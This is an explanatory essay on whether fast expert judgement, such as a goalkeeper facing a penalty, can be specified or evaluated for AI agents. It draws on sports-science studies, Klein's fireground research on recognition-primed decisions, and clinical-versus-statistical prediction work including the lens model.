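# Can expert intuition in fast, adversarial settings be specified or evaluated for AI agents?

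## Fast expert judgement and what it means to specify or evaluate it

Expert intuition is the ability of experienced people to judge a situation correctly, often within seconds, without working out the answer and often without being able to explain it afterwards. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, first in chess masters and later in fire commanders, nurses and military officers. Developers now build AI agents (systems that observe a situation and choose actions in it) for settings that change by the second and involve an opponent trying to win, where a human expert would rely on intuition. To give an agent this kind of judgement, a developer has to specify it in a form that can guide how the agent is built or trained, then evaluate the agent by measuring whether it has the skill.

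The penalty kick in football is a small example of the problem, and sport scientists have measured nearly every part of it. The goalkeeper must start moving before the ball's path is clear, relying on cues in the taker's movements that he probably couldn't list in full, while the taker tries to mislead him.

### The penalty kick

Ridderinkhof, Snoek and colleagues (2022) report in *Action Intentions, Predictive Processing, and Mind Reading* that a well-hit penalty crosses the goal line about 600 milliseconds after the kick, and that a keeper needs on average about as long to respond and get there. Once the ball is in flight, a keeper can predict where it will land with 98% accuracy, but by then it is too late to set off. The useful information has to come earlier, from the taker's body. The supporting foot goes down about 250 milliseconds before contact, and its orientation alone is about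 80% informative about the direction of the kick. At 100 milliseconds before contact, the run-up, supporting leg and torso together are about 85% informative. Each of these is a valid cue, an observable sign reliably connected to what one has to judge. Waiting for better cues leaves less time to move, and most penalties go in whatever the keeper does. Bundesliga keepers stop 18.8% of them.

A goalkeeper with a quarter of a second to choose a dive has to rely on intuition, a judgement that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists from rival research traditions, both accepted Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). On this account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which provides the answer. Skilled intuition is then recognition of a pattern learned from experience,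 no different in principle from noticing that a friend looks tired. Experienced goalkeepers do seem to look for particular patterns. In *Visual search, anticipation and expertise in soccer goalkeepers* (2002), where participants responded to penalties with a joystick, experts predicted the direction better than novices and waited longer before moving. The experts watched the kicker's legs and the ball, while the novices spent more time looking at the trunk, arms and hips.

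Some of what a keeper goes by is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully state. Catching a ball relies on such knowledge. People who run forward or back to catch a ball adjust their speed so that their angle of gaze keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who thought themselves above average at ball games how they knew which way to run. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was a physics student working it out from first principles on the spot. Some of the others credited "experience", and the rest said they judged by the top of the ball's arc, which a catcher cannot see. In a later experiment, nine people caught balls while attending to their own gaze, then chose from seven descriptions of what it had done. One of the nine chose correctly for the catch nearest to eye level.

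Psychologists still dispute how far such findings go, and skilled people are sometimes aware of what their skill relies on. Jackson and Mogan (2007), in *Advance visual information, awareness and anticipation skill*, found that better tennis players were more aware of the information behind their judgements. The evidence on penalty kicks is mixed. Poulter, Jackson and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of learning condition on perceptual anticipation, awareness, and visual search*, explicitly taught one group of beginners how to predict the direction of a kick and had another group just watch football matches. Both groups improved by similar amounts, but only the taught group became more aware of the relevant cues. The ability to use the cues is therefore at least partly separate from the ability to name them.

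Other people may be able to state what the keeper cannot. Reed and colleagues could write down the rule that their participants followed but could not report. More generally, Kahneman and Klein hold that the cues behind any genuinely skilled intuition must be specifiable in principle, even if the expert does not know what they are.

### Three ways to specify the skill

However a developer builds an agent to keep goal, the result is a policy, the rule or network that turns what the agent observes into an action. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy built for the video game *EA SPORTS FC 25* to control the keeper's positioning in open play. It takes in 110 numbers about the keeper, the ball, and the nearest opponents and teammates. It outputs two numbers for the position to move towards and one for how hard to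 move.

A developer can specify such a policy as a list of rules, each pairing a cue with a response. Human keepers have tried this too. At the 2006 World Cup, an assistant coach gave the German keeper Jens Lehmann a sheet of paper with the probable direction of each Argentine taker's kick. Lehmann consulted it and saved two penalties, which put Germany into the semi-final. However, *Dueling in the penalty box* (Memmert, Hüttermann and colleagues, 2013) reports that such information tends to be of little use. In robot football, the standard form is a state machine, a program with a fixed set of situations, a behaviour for each and conditions for switching between them. *RoboCupSoccer Review* (2023) lists one such keeper that saved 64.6% of shots. Another positioned itself properly 84% of the time but saved only 62% of the trajectories tested, which shows that good positioning does not guarantee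 a save. Rules can therefore produce a working goalkeeper, at least against robots.

Specifying by result means leaving the cues out and stating what the keeper should achieve. The statement takes the form of an objective, the quantity an agent is trained or told to maximise. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the agent receives a number called a reward after each action, and the objective is the expected sum of these rewards,

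$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1}\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the four-legged robot in *Creating a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robotic Goalkeeper with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the dominant reward is 1 if the ball's speed is zero and 0 otherwise. A save with the trunk earns reasonably well, just as a save with the foot does. Nothing in that objective describes goalkeeping, and training has to find the timing and the movements.

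An agent may earn a high reward by playing in ways that no human keeper would. A simulated keeper never tires, so it can save more shots by moving far more than a person could. Sestini and colleagues therefore asked a professional goalkeeper how a real keeper would act in a set of training situations, and based the reward function on the answers. It rewards saves, encourages play near the middle line and penalises unnecessary movement.

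The remaining option is specification by example, where the developer trains the agent on recordings of good keepers or on experts' ratings of what it does. In *Humanoid Goalkeeper*, Ren, Long and colleagues (2025) extracted human movements from video, trained a second network to distinguish them from the robot's, and rewarded the robot when its movements passed for human. They tested it in simulation, with balls in the air for half a second to a second. A version trained on the human movements without the goalkeeping reward stopped 9% of shots, a version with only the goalkeeping reward stopped 32%, and a version with both stopped 81%. This is good evidence that examples and a reward for results can each supply something the other lacks. It is weaker evidence about examples in general, because these recordings showed how to move but included no taker for the keeper to read. Even the version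 with both responds to any ball it detects, including balls that are going wide.

Ratings can serve a similar purpose. In the video-game project, professional goalkeepers and testers watched the trained agent and turned each situation they thought it handled badly into a new training exercise. In one such situation, the agent's success rate rose from 28% to 78%, then fell to 69% as further rounds of training addressed other complaints.

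### Two ways to evaluate it

We can evaluate a keeper by results (counting saves) or by agreement with experts (checking whether the keeper does what good keepers do or approve of). A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing agents, can use either method.

Sestini and colleagues scored goalkeepers both by outcome and by agreement with designers' expectations, and the two measures ranked the keepers differently. On 2,000 shots not used in training, the learned keeper saved 73% and the game's older, hand-written keeper saved 66%. On 344 test situations, each with conditions for whether the keeper's behaviour met the designers' expectations, the older keeper scored 94% and the learned one 91.5%. The second result is weak evidence because the designers had made most of those tests with the older keeper in mind. Scoring by agreement always carries this risk, since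 the score depends on whose expectations went into the test and when.

Results have a different weakness, which is noise. If an average Bundesliga keeper faced 100 penalties, chance alone would typically move his save rate by about four percentage points in either direction, and 100 is a lot for one keeper. A single dive is almost no evidence of judgement, because the keeper may read the kick perfectly and still concede, or guess and save it. Simulating thousands of shots gets round this, provided that the simulated takers resemble real ones. When Sestini and colleagues had an experienced human play against both keepers over 400 short games, the learned keeper conceded in 25% and the older one in 29%, a gap that chance could easily produce.

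A skill that cannot be specified can sometimes still be evaluated, because people often recognise a good performance that they could not have described beforehand. Kahneman and Klein give the example of chess stars such as Fischer and Kasparov, who saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own but could see were right once led through the idea. Similarly, few people quickly find the one word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*, but everyone accepts "sky" when they hear it. A coach may likewise be unable to write down when a keeper should commit himself, but still be able to pick out the better of two dives on video. A developer can feed such evaluations back into training, as with the testers' complaints above.

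Recognition has limits as a way to evaluate skill, though. The grandmasters needed someone to explain the move to them, and a judge who has seen the ball go in may be rating the outcome rather than the dive. An exact specification may not help with evaluation either. "The ball's speed is zero" is exact, but it doesn't help a coach decide whether the robot keeps goal well.

### What "fast" and "adversarial" add

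Speed matters because it limits search, which means computing the consequences of possible actions before choosing, as opposed to acting on the policy's first output. A chess program with an hour to spare can make up for a mediocre first impression by looking ahead. A keeper cannot. For an agent the relevant quantity is latency, the time between its observation and its response. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a benchmark of games that keep running while the agent decides, writes this as

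$$L_i = t_i^r - t_i^o,$$

with $t_i^o$ the moment of observation and $t_i^r$ the moment of response for the agent's $i$-th decision. There may be a further delay before the game applies the action, and what counts is the state of the game at that later moment. An agent that takes two seconds to choose the correct side has chosen it for a ball that is already in the net.

Evaluators can remove time pressure by pausing the game while the model computes. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 34 browser games, can do this so that scores reflect the model's decisions and not its speed. That is sensible to measure, but it leaves out a good part of a goalkeeper's skill. How much slowness matters depends on the setting. *AutoPILOT* (2026) separates games in which an idle agent only loses time, such as a truck race, from hostile ones in which slow thinking causes failure.

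An adversary can influence the cues that an expert relies on. This distinguishes adversarial settings from those where delay is dangerous but there is no opponent, such as a burning building. *Maximising Grip on Deception and Disguise* describes two ways a penalty taker can use this influence. The taker can disguise the shot by hiding its true direction for as long as possible, so that the keeper must either wait too long or dive on poor information. The taker can also deceive the keeper by falsely signalling one direction before switching to the other.

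The taker may also be reading the keeper. Memmert and colleagues describe some takers who choose a side in advance and ignore the keeper, and others who watch him and shoot where he is not going. In a computer version of the task, people could change direction if the keeper figure moved about 400 milliseconds before they acted. A keeper who knows this can feint early. The orientation of the taker's supporting foot is thus a valid cue only until takers learn to fake it. A keeper who scores well on a fixed set of recorded kicks might do worse against a taker who has studied him.

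Air combat has both features, since a pilot has seconds to act on the movements of an opponent who is trying to hide his intentions. Much of cyber defence does too, since an intruder makes hostile traffic look ordinary and may act faster than an analyst can read the logs. Competitive video games such as *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2* also have both features, and trained agents have beaten professional players at them.

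### Four positions

Researchers from four traditions disagree about whether anyone can specify or measure fast expert judgement. Naturalistic decision making is the study of how experienced people decide in real working conditions. Its field researchers hold that experts recognise a situation as typical and take the first action that fits (the recognition-primed decision model, or RPD model), and that skilled interviewing can reveal the cues they use. Sceptics from the heuristics-and-biases tradition, which studies the systematic errors of intuitive judgement, hold that intuition deserves trust only where the environment offers valid cues and the expert has had a proper chance to learn them. Philosophers of tacit knowledge, following Michael Polanyi, hold that people know more than they can say, so no set of rules will fully describe an expert's skill. Researchers who train game-playing agents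 hold that nobody has to put the skill into words, because an agent can learn fast judgement from the results of its own play.

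## The field researchers' case: experts recognise situations, and their cues can be elicited

Naturalistic decision making grew out of interviews with firefighters. In 1985 the US Army hired Gary Klein's small company to study how experienced people make decisions when they have only seconds and lives are at stake. Klein's team guessed that fire commanders would be too rushed to weigh many options and would compare only two, which the team considered a radical hypothesis. The first fire chief Klein interviewed told him the conversation would be short because he didn't make decisions. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's training company, ShadowBox Training, reports that the chief said he just followed protocol, but admitted it wasn't written down when Klein asked to see it.

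The field researchers use interviews like this one to support both their claims, that experts act by recognising situations and that an interviewer can draw out the experts' cues. The second claim matters more to a developer, who could build a list of cues into an agent or check an agent against it.

### The fireground study

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with 12 to 37 years of firefighting experience, 23 on average. Most described a single incident that had challenged them, usually from the past year. The 32 incidents were 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. The team found 156 decision points in them, about five per incident. By the officers' estimates, 78% of these decisions took less than a minute. The team judged that 61% came when a fire was about to get out of control or somebody's life was in danger.

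The commanders didn't think they had made any decisions, so the team counted any moment at which a commander could have acted differently as a decision point. If he couldn't think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what mistake a novice might have made, and sometimes suggested an alternative themselves. The team then coded how he had arrived at his action. One fire, at an oil pumping station, was so unlike the rest that they counted it separately.

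| How the commander arrived at the action | Other incidents | Pumping station | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation as typical | 114 | 10 | 124 |
| Remembered one particular earlier incident | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Constructed a new option | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Compared two or more options | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| All decision points | 134 | 22 | 156 |

Commanders went straight from the situation to an action in 127 cases (81%), including three in which they recalled a particular incident. They compared options side by side in 18 cases (under 12%), and even then they usually based the decision on a single consideration. One commander, who had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, chose a ladder rather than what remained of the stair frame because the ladder was safer.

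The pumping station fire shows how experienced people responded to a situation they didn't recognise. An oil tank had ruptured in midwinter and was burning with flames over 50 feet high. The chiefs of the local fire companies had never seen anything like it. They argued over what to do for two days, took the third day off to plan, and finally brought in consultants who had fought such fires and knew at once what was needed. One chief said, "our heads were like stone." This case is the closest the study comes to an experiment, but the chiefs also had days to think and several departments to coordinate, either of which could have led to more deliberation.

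A follow-up in 1987 compared very experienced fire commanders with relatively inexperienced ones. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) reports that the less experienced commanders deliberated more about options and relied less on recognition, though side-by-side comparison still accounted for less than 12.5% of cases. When commanders deliberated, they more often considered what was happening than what to do. Taynor and colleagues also studied 110 decision points among 17 people commanding the response to a large forest fire. Recognition again predominated in decisions about fighting the fire. In the 28% of decisions that concerned organisation and negotiation, most commanders analysed several options.

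The lower of the original study's two percentages, the share of cases in which commanders reported comparing options, is more secure because it is close to what the interviewers heard. The higher one, the share in which commanders recognised a typical situation, rests on the team's interpretation of most of the remaining cases. But the share of comparisons is low partly because the count includes moments when only the interviewer saw an alternative.

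Klein and colleagues also had trouble distinguishing recognition from following a rule of the form "if x, then do y". They left the category for rules empty because they found none that a complete novice could safely apply. For example, the rule "if the roof is about to collapse, get out" is no use to a novice, because he can't tell when a roof is about to collapse.

### One rescue, step by step

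The team explained the commanders' decisions with the recognition-primed decision model, which Klein and MacGregor (1988) describe in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*. In this model, an expert who recognises a situation as typical also knows which goals are achievable, which cues to watch, what to expect and what people usually do in such a case. In the simplest version, the expert takes the usual action at once. With more time, he evaluates actions one at a time, without comparing them, by imagining carrying each one out. He starts with the most usual action, and if he foresees a problem, he adjusts it or drops it and considers the next most usual.

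An incident from the fireground study shows all of these steps. A rescue squad found a semi-conscious woman who had come off an overpass and was lying face down across a metal bar supporting a sign over an interstate highway. Two of the squad climbed out and held on to her. The lieutenant in charge recognised what kind of job this was, and his goal was to secure her without losing any of his crew. He expected that somebody might slip, so he had a ladder truck block the traffic below and raise its ladder.

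The usual method was to put her in a Kingsley harness, which snaps on from the front. The lieutenant imagined moving her into position for it and realised that this would endanger both her and the crew. He imagined attaching it from behind and thought it would strain her back. Tests the next day showed he was right. He rejected the harness and considered the next standard tool, a Howd strap, which also attaches from the front. He tried to think of another way to use the strap, but found none simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It goes on from behind and has one buckle. He called for one less than a minute after reaching the overpass.

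The belt was a mistake because ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman was slender. She slid through it and fell into the arms of the crew on the ladder below. The lieutenant realised only afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists. The incident illustrates the model well but doesn't make a strong case for it. By imagining each action, the lieutenant found the flaws in two standard tools but didn't notice that the belt was too big, and the rescue succeeded because he had also sent for a ladder. Scoring him only by the result would have missed his mistake.

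Expectations matter most when events violate them. In another incident, a captain and his crew were hosing down flames on the lower floor of a house when he noticed that the room stayed very hot and was oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The real fire had been in the basement. The captain attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he was reacting to a mismatch between the fire and his expectations, since a fire that hot is usually noisy and water usually cools it.

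### How good is the first option?

An expert who takes the first action that comes to mind will do well only if that action is usually good. The interviews couldn't show whether it was, so Klein and three colleagues tested this on chess players in 1995, with results reported in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997). Sixteen skilled players thought aloud over four positions from games that panels of grandmasters had analysed, and the researchers recorded the first move each player mentioned in each position. Of the 64 first moves, 41 were moves the grandmasters had considered playable. Only 20 of the 124 legal moves were playable, so random choice would have produced about ten playable first moves.

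This supports the model, but random choice is a weak baseline, because most legal moves in chess are bad in ways that a casual player can see. A comparison with weaker players would show how much of the 41 comes from expertise. Also, 23 of the first moves, over a third, were not playable. A fire commander with that record would need the step in which he imagines the action before ordering it.

Johnson and Raab applied the idea to handball in *Take The First* (2003). They objected that most experiments on decision making give people a list of options, whereas a player has to come up with his own. Their proposed heuristic is to choose one of the first options that come to mind, because an experienced player's best options tend to come early and further searching mostly adds worse ones. Later work on handball partly supports this. In *When to blink and when to think*, 54 players of different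 levels chose what to do in attacking situations in a laboratory. Those who preferred intuition to deliberation chose faster and better, and the experts were the most intuitive group.

Other results fit the model less well. *Elite Players Invest Additional Time for Making Better Embodied Choices* had handball players respond with the movements they would use in a game, and the elite players took longer than the amateurs and chose better. The expert goalkeepers described earlier also waited longer than novices before moving. So an expert's judgement may come from recognition without being as fast as possible, and an agent that always responds as soon as it can would be a poor copy. *Does Playing Experience Improve Coaching* studied soccer players and coaches and found no significant difference in the quality of first choices between higher- and lower-skilled groups. This is weak evidence against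 the model, because the test had only about a one in five chance of detecting a difference of the size observed.

### Getting at the cues

Klein and his colleagues developed their interviews into a procedure called the critical decision method, which concentrates on unusual incidents. Klein and MacGregor explain that experts handle routine cases so automatically that they have little to say about them, and that in entirely new cases they are no longer experts. Interviewers therefore ask about the cases in between, which were difficult but which the experts handled well because of their experience.

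In the guide for the fireground interviews, the officer picks an incident and tells the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then goes back over it with him to build a timeline of what happened and what he could see or hear at each point. At each decision point, the interviewer asks what the officer was trying to achieve, what information he had, whether he considered doing anything else and how long he took. Some of the most useful questions are how a less experienced officer might have gone wrong, and at what stage of his own career the officer wouldn't have known what to do. An interview took about two hours, and the team then spent three to seven hours coding each incident.

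A fire in a plastics factory shows what such an interview can add to a manual. Standard guidance required commanders to be able to tell when water is hitting the seat of the fire but didn't explain how. The commander in this case had aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke and was waiting for the smoke to turn white, which should take 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the fire. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. The interview produced a cue, a change to look for and a time limit, which a developer could write into an agent.

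The method's best-known success came in a neonatal intensive care unit. Nurses there could detect life-threatening infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't describe how. Kahneman and Klein recount that Crandall and Getchell-Reiter took the nurses through specific incidents and identified cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital, then created a programme to teach new nurses the early signs.

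This is strong evidence that people can know more than they first say, and that the right questions can recover some of it. The new cues also make it unlikely that the nurses were just repeating their textbooks. Confirmation by other nurses is weaker support, since people with the same training may share the same mistaken beliefs. Blood tests provide a stronger check because they can show whether infants with a cue are infected more often than those without it. A fire commander's cues are harder to check because he seldom finds out what would have happened if he had done something else.

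The method probably suits some skills better than others. A nurse can remember the afternoon a baby's colour worried her and go back over it step by step. Nobody remembers catching a ball that way, and even many questions about past catches probably would not have revealed the angle of gaze that catchers rely on.

### Memory, reputation and results

The fireground study relies on what commanders said about their own thinking, sometimes years later. Psychologists had good reason to be wary of such accounts, because Nisbett and Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often report their own mental processes inaccurately.

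Klein and colleagues replied that people remember unusual events at work better than routine ones, and that more than a third of the incidents were less than three months old. The interviewers asked what a commander had seen, heard and thought at a given moment, and never simply asked why he had acted. They first tried to get him to describe rules, calculations or a choice between options, and asked about other ways of deciding only when that failed. The team also argued that, because its own hypothesis was that commanders would compare options, commanders who wanted to please the interviewers would have reported more comparisons. Instead, they insisted that they hadn't made any.

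That is a good answer to the charge that the interviewers led the commanders to the result, but it doesn't address forgetting. A commander who briefly weighed two options and then spent an hour carrying out one may remember only that one. The story of the collapsing floor also shows how accounts can become tidier. The captain was describing an event from ten years earlier. In the main text of the report, the floor collapses within a minute after the crew have left. In the fuller account in the appendix, the captain is still inside, because he stayed to look for a man he had sent out for a break, and he escapes through a window.

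Watching events as they happen would remove some of these doubts. In Brezovic, Klein and Thordsen's *Decision Making in Armored Platoon Command*, a researcher rode in the tank with each student platoon leader and his trainer, so all three saw the events that the interviews later covered. A witness can confirm what happened and when, but not what the platoon leader was thinking.

Klein and colleagues also did not formally check the coding. Researchers usually do this by having two people code the same interviews independently and measuring how often they agree. The team thought this impractical with so many incidents, so members read and criticised one another's work instead. They presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model. Later studies have made the hypothesis more credible. Klein reports that recognition accounted for between 50% and 95% of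 decisions by experienced people in fields from tank command to engineering design, and that other research teams found similar patterns among British Army officers and airline crews.

A more serious gap is that nobody measured how good the commanders were. Some fire departments chose which officers the researchers interviewed, and all the commanders counted as experts because of their rank and experience. Klein and MacGregor admit that neither is always a good guide to performance, and that talkative people are more willing to sit through an interview. Kahneman and Klein say that most field studies define experts by the judgement of their peers, for example that a fire would have spread less if a particular captain had been in charge. Peers often know who is good, but they may also be judging by confidence or by a few fires that happened to go well.

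The fireground study also did not set out to measure whether the decisions were correct, and some were wrong. One captain saw fire in a laundry chute from the basement of an apartment building and quickly judged, wrongly, that it could be stopped at the second floor. His crews took hoses to the first, second and third floors in turn, but each time the fire had already gone past. When he saw flames at the top of the front stairs, he again recognised the situation quickly, and switched from fighting the fire to getting people out.

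A developer can therefore learn a good deal from the study about how experienced commanders think they decide, but rather little about whether they decide well. That may be enough for building an agent that acts like a commander, but it isn't enough for building one that puts out fires.

### When there may be an enemy

An opponent in battle or at a penalty kick can fake the cues an expert relies on, which doesn't happen at a fire. Klein and MacGregor describe a battle commander who reacts wrongly because the enemy shows him some of the activity that preceded a particular move last time. He acts on the resemblance and ignores what else the activity could mean. They give this as an example of the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. ShadowBox Training counts the same heuristic among the components of the recognition-primed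 decision model, and argues that it works well in people with enough relevant experience. If both are right, a commander who falls for a feint is judging by resemblance in much the same way as one who reads the situation correctly.

A commander's expectations offer some protection against feints, which rarely reproduce everything that would accompany the real move. If he knows what else he should see, he may notice what is missing, as the captain did when the room stayed hot. But this protection works only until the opponent learns what the commander expects, and experience of opponents who don't deceive won't prepare him for one who does.

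Naturalistic decision making took shape as a field after a military disaster. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the advanced Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which aimed to improve officers' displays and the training of individuals and teams. Thirty researchers who studied firefighters, military officers, nuclear plant controllers and others met in 1989 to work out what they had in common, and the field became a recognisable movement.

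Klein and three colleagues later studied real air-defence incidents aboard Aegis cruisers. The officers relied mainly on recognition and compared options less than 5% of the time, even less often than the fire commanders. This extends the model to a setting where there may be an enemy, but it doesn't show that recognition is reliable there, because an officer who instantly recognised an attack that wasn't happening would also be counted as using recognition.

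The *Vincennes* is also only indirect evidence about deception, because the airliner wasn't trying to deceive anyone. It shows that experts with excellent equipment can misread an ambiguous contact when they have reason to fear an attack. Lack of practice may be part of the explanation. Fire commanders have been through hundreds of house fires, while a naval officer may never have faced a real attack from the air. The sceptics question how much practice an expert needs, and of what kind, and Klein accepts much of their argument in his joint paper with Kahneman.

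### From interviews to machines

The Army had machines in mind when it funded this research. Klein and MacGregor presented the critical decision method as a way to build knowledge-based systems (programs that apply expert knowledge to a particular task) and to train people. They thought the usual ways of extracting expert knowledge missed its perceptual part, and that a system built from that knowledge would miss it too.

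Klein and colleagues recommended that decision aids help a commander understand the situation. They predicted that a commander under time pressure would ignore a list of options or do worse with one. Klein later wrote that aids built around comparing options had proved less useful as problems became more complex.

The equivalent advice for an agent would be to make sure it can detect the experts' cues and predicts what should happen next, so that it can notice when a plan isn't working. An agent directing hoses could reconsider where the fire is if it sees no white smoke after a minute. The research gives no reason for an agent to avoid comparing options if it can do so in time. Klein argues that recognition suits experienced people who are short of time and face changing conditions and unclear goals. He recommends comparison when somebody has to find the best option or the problem takes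 a lot of computation.

Klein also argues that where nobody can define the best decision, we can judge novices by the cues and strategies that experienced people use. A benchmark could judge agents the same way, by testing whether they notice what the experts notice. For example, an agent that chose the ladder belt might score well.

Some cues are also harder to pass on. At the plastics factory, firefighters on the roof reported that it felt spongy, a sign that fire might be burning underneath. The commander went up to check for himself, because any roof can feel spongy to inexperienced people, and then ordered everyone off. An interviewer can add the spongy roof to a list of cues, and a developer can give that list to an agent. But as Klein and colleagues concede, "There is no way to describe what a spongy roof feels like." Firefighters learn the difference by walking on both spongy and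 solid roofs.

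## The sceptics' case: intuition deserves trust only under certain conditions

Firefighters can learn what a dangerous roof feels like because how it feels depends on what is burning underneath, and because they walk on enough roofs to find out which ones were safe. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition argue that many professionals lack one or both of these advantages. These professionals still have intuitions, which feel to them just like skill.

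Daniel Kahneman, who founded the tradition with Amos Tversky, ran into this problem as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After the field tests and an interview, he felt he knew each candidate and could tell how well the candidate would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity. In 1955 he read a book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl that helped him make sense of it.

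### Clinicians against formulas

Meehl's book, published the year before, reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as academic success or violence. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians ignored base rates, or how common each outcome is. For example, a clinician alarmed by a patient's history may predict violence without considering how few such patients become violent.

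Later studies also favour formulas over experts, but less consistently. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in eight, with no real difference in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. A tie is not evidence that the expert judges badly, though the formula may still be worth using because it is cheaper.

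Kahneman and Klein don't conclude from these studies that clinicians are inept. The formulas were often wrong too, and the studies didn't show clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula used. Most of the tasks offered only weak and uncertain cues. Statistical analysis finds such cues in past records better than a person does, and a formula then weighs them the same way every time.

The formulas in most of these contests came from records of what had happened. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula derived only from a clinician's own judgements could beat that clinician. In his data, 29 clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. For each clinician,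 Goldberg ignored these diagnoses and calculated the 11 weights, one per score, that best reproduced the clinician's ratings.

Of the 29 models, 86% agreed with the diagnoses better than the clinicians they were modelled on. The typical margin was small, with a correlation of 0.31 for the model and 0.28 for the clinician, where 1 would be perfect and 0 worthless. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still beat the clinicians in 72% of comparisons. A formula that simply added three of the scores and subtracted two correlated 0.44 with the diagnoses, while the best of the 29 clinicians reached 0.39. Many psychologists at the time believed that telling the two groups apart depended on subtle patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum can't capture.

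Goldberg's models are a very simple case of specification by example. His result shows that an agent trained this way can be better than the expert, although a developer might reasonably expect it to be at best as good.

### Why a copy can beat the original

The explanation comes from the lens model, a way of analysing judgement that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It treats the judgement and the true outcome as two things that both depend on the same cues. A researcher fits one weighted sum of the cues to the outcomes and another to the person's judgements, then compares them. The person's accuracy is

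$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2},$$

where

- $r$ is the correlation between the person's judgements and the outcomes;
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcomes and the sum fitted to them, which measures how predictable the environment is from these cues;
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judgements and the sum fitted to them, which measures how consistently the person follows a fixed weighting;
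- $G$ is the correlation between the two sums, which measures how well the person's weights match the right ones;
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the person uses something valid that the sums miss, such as an extra cue or a telling combination of cues.

A model of the judge follows its weights perfectly, so $R_s$ becomes 1, the second term disappears and its accuracy is $G R_e$.

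Suppose a judge weighs the cues almost perfectly ($G = 0.95$), with $R_e$ and $R_s$ both at 0.7 and $C$ at zero. His accuracy is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.47. The accuracy of a model of his judgments is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. The model has no extra information, but it applies his weights the same way every time, whereas he gets bored, tired and distracted, and may judge the same case differently on another day.

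If the judge also uses valid information that the model lacks, he can make up the difference. He overtakes his model when

$$C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2} > G\,R_e\,(1-R_s).$$

In the example, $0.51\,C$ has to exceed about 0.20, so $C$ has to exceed about 0.39. The same calculation with Goldberg's figures shows one judge doing worse than his model and another doing better. The pooled judge in the table is the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings.

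| | $G$ | $R_e$ | $R_s$ | Actual $C$ | $C$ needed to beat the model | Judge | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Goldberg's typical clinician | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Goldberg's pooled judge | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The typical clinician knew something that the model of his judgements missed, but not enough to make up for his inconsistency. Averaging the judgements of 29 clinicians removed most of the inconsistency and kept the extra knowledge, so the average was more accurate than a model of it. The average was also more accurate than the typical clinician's model. A developer who can get several experts to judge the same cases should therefore consider averaging their judgements before training an agent on them.

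The pattern Goldberg found in one task is general. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled lens-model results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the average for models of those judges was 0.64. The models were more accurate on average in every kind of task that Karelaia and Hogarth compared, including those with expert judges and those outside the laboratory. These figures probably overstate the models' advantage slightly, because the models weren't tested on new cases. Researchers had also designed many of the laboratory tasks so that a judge could know nothing useful beyond the weighted sum.

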